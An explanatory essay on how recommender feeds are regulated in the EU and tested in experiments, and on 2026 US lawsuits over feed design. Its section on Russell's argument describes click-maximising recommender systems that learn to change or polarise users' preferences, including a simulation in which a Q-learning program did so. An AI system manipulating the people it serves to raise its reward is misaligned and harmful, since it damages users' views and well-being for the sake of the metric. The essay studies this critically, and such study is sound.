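European lawmakers came close to classifying the largest platforms' feeds as high-risk AI. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* records that the European Parliament's compromise text of May 2023 added the recommender systems of "very large online platforms" to the AI Act's high-risk list. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the entry covered systems that social media platforms of this size use to recommend content made by other users. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) lists it alongside another addition, AI meant to influence how people vote.

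The final AI Act of 2024 kept the entry on voting but dropped the one on recommender systems. Negotiators had an obvious reason to drop it, because a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already regulated the same companies. The AI Act's preamble also relies on the DSA for AI models that very large platforms build into their services. If a platform follows the DSA's rules on risk, regulators should presume that it has met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless a serious risk appears that the DSA does not cover.

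The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines designated by the European Commission as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, and consider how the design of the recommender system contributes. The companies must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed would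 qualify, but they do not have to make it the default.

Unlike the AI Act, the DSA has no exemption for systems already in use, so the same duties apply to a feed from 2012 and one from last month. A company can't comply just by showing that its feed is no worse than last year's or a rival's, because the DSA's risk assessment covers the risks that exist rather than the risks a change adds. But the law sets no numerical limit on those risks, and each company writes the first assessment of its own feed.

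The largest feeds therefore remained regulated after the entry was dropped from the AI Act. Parliament's version would have added technical duties on how a company builds a system, for example on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The DSA's duties concern the effects of the whole service on users and society.

The division matters more for new AI systems that do similar work, because their duties depend on what they rank and how many people use them.

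| Service | High-risk duties under the AI Act | Systemic-risk duties under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Social media feed with 100 million EU users | No | Yes, once designated |
| The same software on a network with 5 million EU users | No | No |
| New software that ranks job applicants | Yes, after the Act's deadline | No |
| Chatbot that picks news stories for its users | Usually not | Only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine |

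A chatbot that chose each morning's news for 30 million Europeans could influence them at least as much as a feed does, yet neither law would require its maker to assess the effect on elections. Its maker could argue that it only does what feeds have always done. But the DSA requires yearly assessments and audits for the largest feeds, and anyone who compares the chatbot with one of them should take those duties into account. Otherwise the comparison could make the chatbot look normal even though it isn't subject to the same checks.

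### What happened when researchers changed the feed

The largest early test took place around the 2020 American presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, a collaboration with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Among more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform, a random group saw posts newest first for three months, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

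Guess and colleagues report that people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw fewer posts with insults or slurs. Their political attitudes, including how much they disliked the other party, did not measurably change. Defenders of ranking can fairly say that turning off the algorithm exposed people to more unreliable material without measurably reducing polarisation.

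However, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook's ranked feed in this experiment included emergency changes Meta had made around the election to reduce misinformation. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse by comparison than it would have in an ordinary month.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared posts from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter (now X) users, who answered questions about each post. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by engagement, meaning how likely people were to click, reply or share. Of the political posts it chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer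 the algorithm's political posts to those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility but might have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The audit is good evidence that ranking by engagement is not the same as giving people what they want. It measured reactions to individual posts, so it can't show whether reading such posts for years changes people.

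In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts change how people feel. They ran the experiment on X without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 participants used a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they read. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, and left the feeds of a control group unchanged.

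People who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with roughly three years of change in the American population. Two points is a small shift for one person, and nobody knows whether it would fade or grow over time. But the result makes it hard to argue that the order of posts has no effect on political feeling. The 2020 result doesn't contradict this, because a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

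### The 2026 study of X

A larger study of X appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 with 4,965 active American users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had been using the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

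Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, such as policy priorities and the war in Ukraine, but users who switched the other way did not move back. Neither switch measurably affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

The researchers attribute this to people following conservative activists because of the ranked feed and continuing to follow them afterwards. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts and adds 20 activists after seeing them in the ranked feed. If she then switches to the chronological feed, one in six of the accounts in it belongs to an activist, so her feed still depends on what the algorithm showed her.

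Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the earlier experiment, from 2020, had found no measurable effect from turning the algorithm off. That experiment could not show whether the algorithm had shaped users before the experiment began. A null result from switching off a system that people have used for years is therefore weak evidence that the system never affected them.

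The X study tested only one company's algorithm in one year, soon after the company changed owners. Another platform's ranking might push users in a different direction, or not at all. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond to ranking differently from those who had not.

### Why no experiment supplies a world without feeds

All three randomised experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while nearly everyone else kept theirs. This design is well suited to learning how a feed affects its own reader, but it can't measure effects that reach people through everyone else.

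An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose that a person's hostility towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100, is

hostility = 40 + 1 × (1 if this person's feed is ranked, otherwise 0) + 5 × (share of all feeds that are ranked)

The last term covers what ranking does to society as a whole. Politicians may write angrier posts because those spread further, newspapers may choose headlines to suit the algorithm, and people without an account may hear the results from their friends. Suppose a person's hostility is 46 when every feed is ranked. If researchers switch only that person to a chronological feed, their hostility falls to 45, and the researchers report an effect of one point. If everybody switched, it would fall to 40, an effect of six points. The last term could also be negative, in which case the experiment would make ranking look more harmful than it is.

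A chronological feed therefore changes the order of posts, but people still wrote those posts for an audience they expected to reach through ranked feeds, so it doesn't recreate a feed from before ranking. Researchers who run uplift trials can at least block AI tools for a few hours, but nobody can undo two decades of changes in politics and journalism.

Such comparisons were possible while the technology was spreading. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at those that did not yet, and finds that its arrival worsened students' mental health. The comparison includes effects that pass between students, because a whole college got the site at once. But most of it concerns Facebook before the News Feed existed, so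 it is evidence about social networks more than about ranking. By the time companies introduced today's algorithms, nearly every college had the same platforms, so few colleges without them were left to compare.

Wide use has thus made both the harms and the benefits of feeds harder to measure. A company and its critics can each say that the other side hasn't proved its case about whether the feed harms society. Someone who assumes that existing feeds are safe because nobody has proved them harmful, and then uses them as the baseline for a new system, has put the burden of proof on the critics without arguing that it belongs there.

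Governments could make part of this comparison possible again by introducing new rules region by region. If a country limited ranking for everyone in some cities a year before the others, researchers could compare whole communities. But the longer people had already used ranked feeds, the less researchers could learn about what those people would have been like if they had never used them.

### Russell's claim that algorithms make people predictable

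Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks can get more of them by making people's preferences easier to predict, rather than only learning what people like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may push users towards such views. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever earns clicks.

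Predictable readers are more valuable to a platform because its algorithm chooses what they see. Suppose one reader would click on half of all articles, but in no pattern that the algorithm can detect. Whatever the algorithm shows this reader, it gets a click about half the time. Another reader clicks on every angry political article and nothing else, and such articles also make up half of the total. By showing this reader only those articles, the algorithm gets a click every time, which is twice as often as with the first reader.

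Whether an algorithm would make the first reader into the second depends on how far ahead it is trained to look. Suppose a reader clicks on 30% of varied articles and, at first, on only 20% of angry ones. After 20 angry articles, the reader has acquired a taste for them and clicks on 50%. Over 100 articles, the two strategies earn:

varied articles throughout: 100 × 0.30 = 30 clicks

angry articles throughout: 20 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.50 = 44 clicks

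An algorithm that maximises the next click will always choose varied articles, but one that maximises total clicks over a long period may learn the second strategy despite the early loss. Russell's claim is therefore most convincing for systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions over time.

Simulations support this part of the argument. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tested a program on simulated users. The program used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the trading experiment, and learned to polarise the users with its early recommendations because this made its later ones succeed more often. But the researchers had specified how the simulated users would respond to recommendations, so although the result shows what such a program can learn,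 it doesn't measure how easily real people change.

Real platforms have used reinforcement learning. In a 2019 paper, Google engineers described a version for YouTube that counted rewards over several hours, which is probably too short a period for the program to learn to change someone's politics. Companies also run longer tests and keep whichever version of an algorithm holds users' attention best. These tests could favour versions that change people, even if each version is trained only to predict the next click. This is plausible, but outsiders have little evidence about how often it happens.

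The experiments on people support a weaker claim. On X, the ranked feed increased activity and lastingly changed whom people followed, which affected what they later saw. But it did not measurably make them more partisan, and nobody tested whether their clicks had become easier to predict. In experiments published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues gave nearly 9,000 people a video site that imitated YouTube and varied how one-sided its recommendations were. This had little short-term effect on political attitudes. Russell's mechanism could still operate over years, but existing evidence does not show that feeds have made the public more predictable.

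A platform could test the claim by randomly assigning new users to either a chronological feed or the ranked one for a year, then showing both groups the same set of posts. If Russell is right, the platform's model should predict clicks better in the group that had used the ranked feed. The platform would need to train the model on equal amounts of data from each group, since more active users generate more data, which would itself improve the predictions.

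### Juries reopen the question

Before 2026, American courts seldom considered whether feeds were safely designed, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what their users post. That year, lawyers got two cases to juries by focusing on how the companies had built and promoted their services.

The first plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that infinite scrolling, constant notifications, autoplaying videos and beauty filters had made the apps addictive. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that in March the jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70% of the total to Meta. Jurors had to find that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems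 and that the apps' design had directly caused her distress, but not that the apps had created those problems.

Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Both companies pointed to abuse in the woman's home and to her therapist's notes, which did not mention social media. They also said that no scientific proof connects social media with mental illness. Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked the jury why people who were having a bad time would "keep using the product". This is Starr's argument from behaviour, and it is weak against a claim of addiction, because addicted people keep using a product even when it harms them.

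The companies have a stronger argument about causes. A civil jury decides what probably happened to one person, and this jury could not compare the woman with a version of herself who grew up without Instagram. Its verdict is not evidence of how feeds affect teenagers in general. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies appealed in July.

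In March, the other jury, in New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety and failing to protect children from sexual predators. In August, a judge there also found that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a serious interference with the public's health or safety. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) lists content recommendations among the features the judge found Meta had used to hold young people's attention. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, of which $420 million will pay for treatment (Ortutay and Yu, 2026).

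But the judge refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The order does require other safeguards for children. PBS News reports that these apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta intends to appeal. If Meta introduced the safeguards there first, researchers could study their effects by comparing the state's teenagers with those elsewhere, but this would not show the effects of the recommendation algorithms.

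Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the changes Meta promised for young users, including a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts. None of the main changes reported would alter what the algorithm is designed to maximise, although the cap would limit how long young users are exposed to it each day.

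About 2,400 other cases remain in federal court and 3,300 in a combined California proceeding, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). In August, the federal appeals court in San Francisco let the federal cases go ahead without deciding whether Section 230 covers claims about design. It held that the law can be a defence against liability but does not stop a lawsuit from starting, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The second Los Angeles trial, involving two teenagers, gave way to confidential settlements with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and Snap was completing one in November, as Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports. The companies deny the allegations and point to their tools for parents and to users' good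 experiences.

Higher courts could still rule that Section 230 protects the design of feeds, which would end many of these cases without a decision on whether the feeds are safe. For now, the verdicts show that long use gives a company little legal protection. American negligence law requires the care that a reasonably careful company would have taken, and an industry's usual practice does not settle what that is. In 1932 an appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges that sank in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios for weather reports, although few owners supplied radios at the time.

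The same reasoning applies to anyone who uses feeds as the baseline for newer AI. In 2025, a company could have defended a feed of AI-generated videos by showing that teenagers found it no harder to stop using than Instagram. A year later, the company would have been comparing its feed to a product that a jury had found negligently designed.
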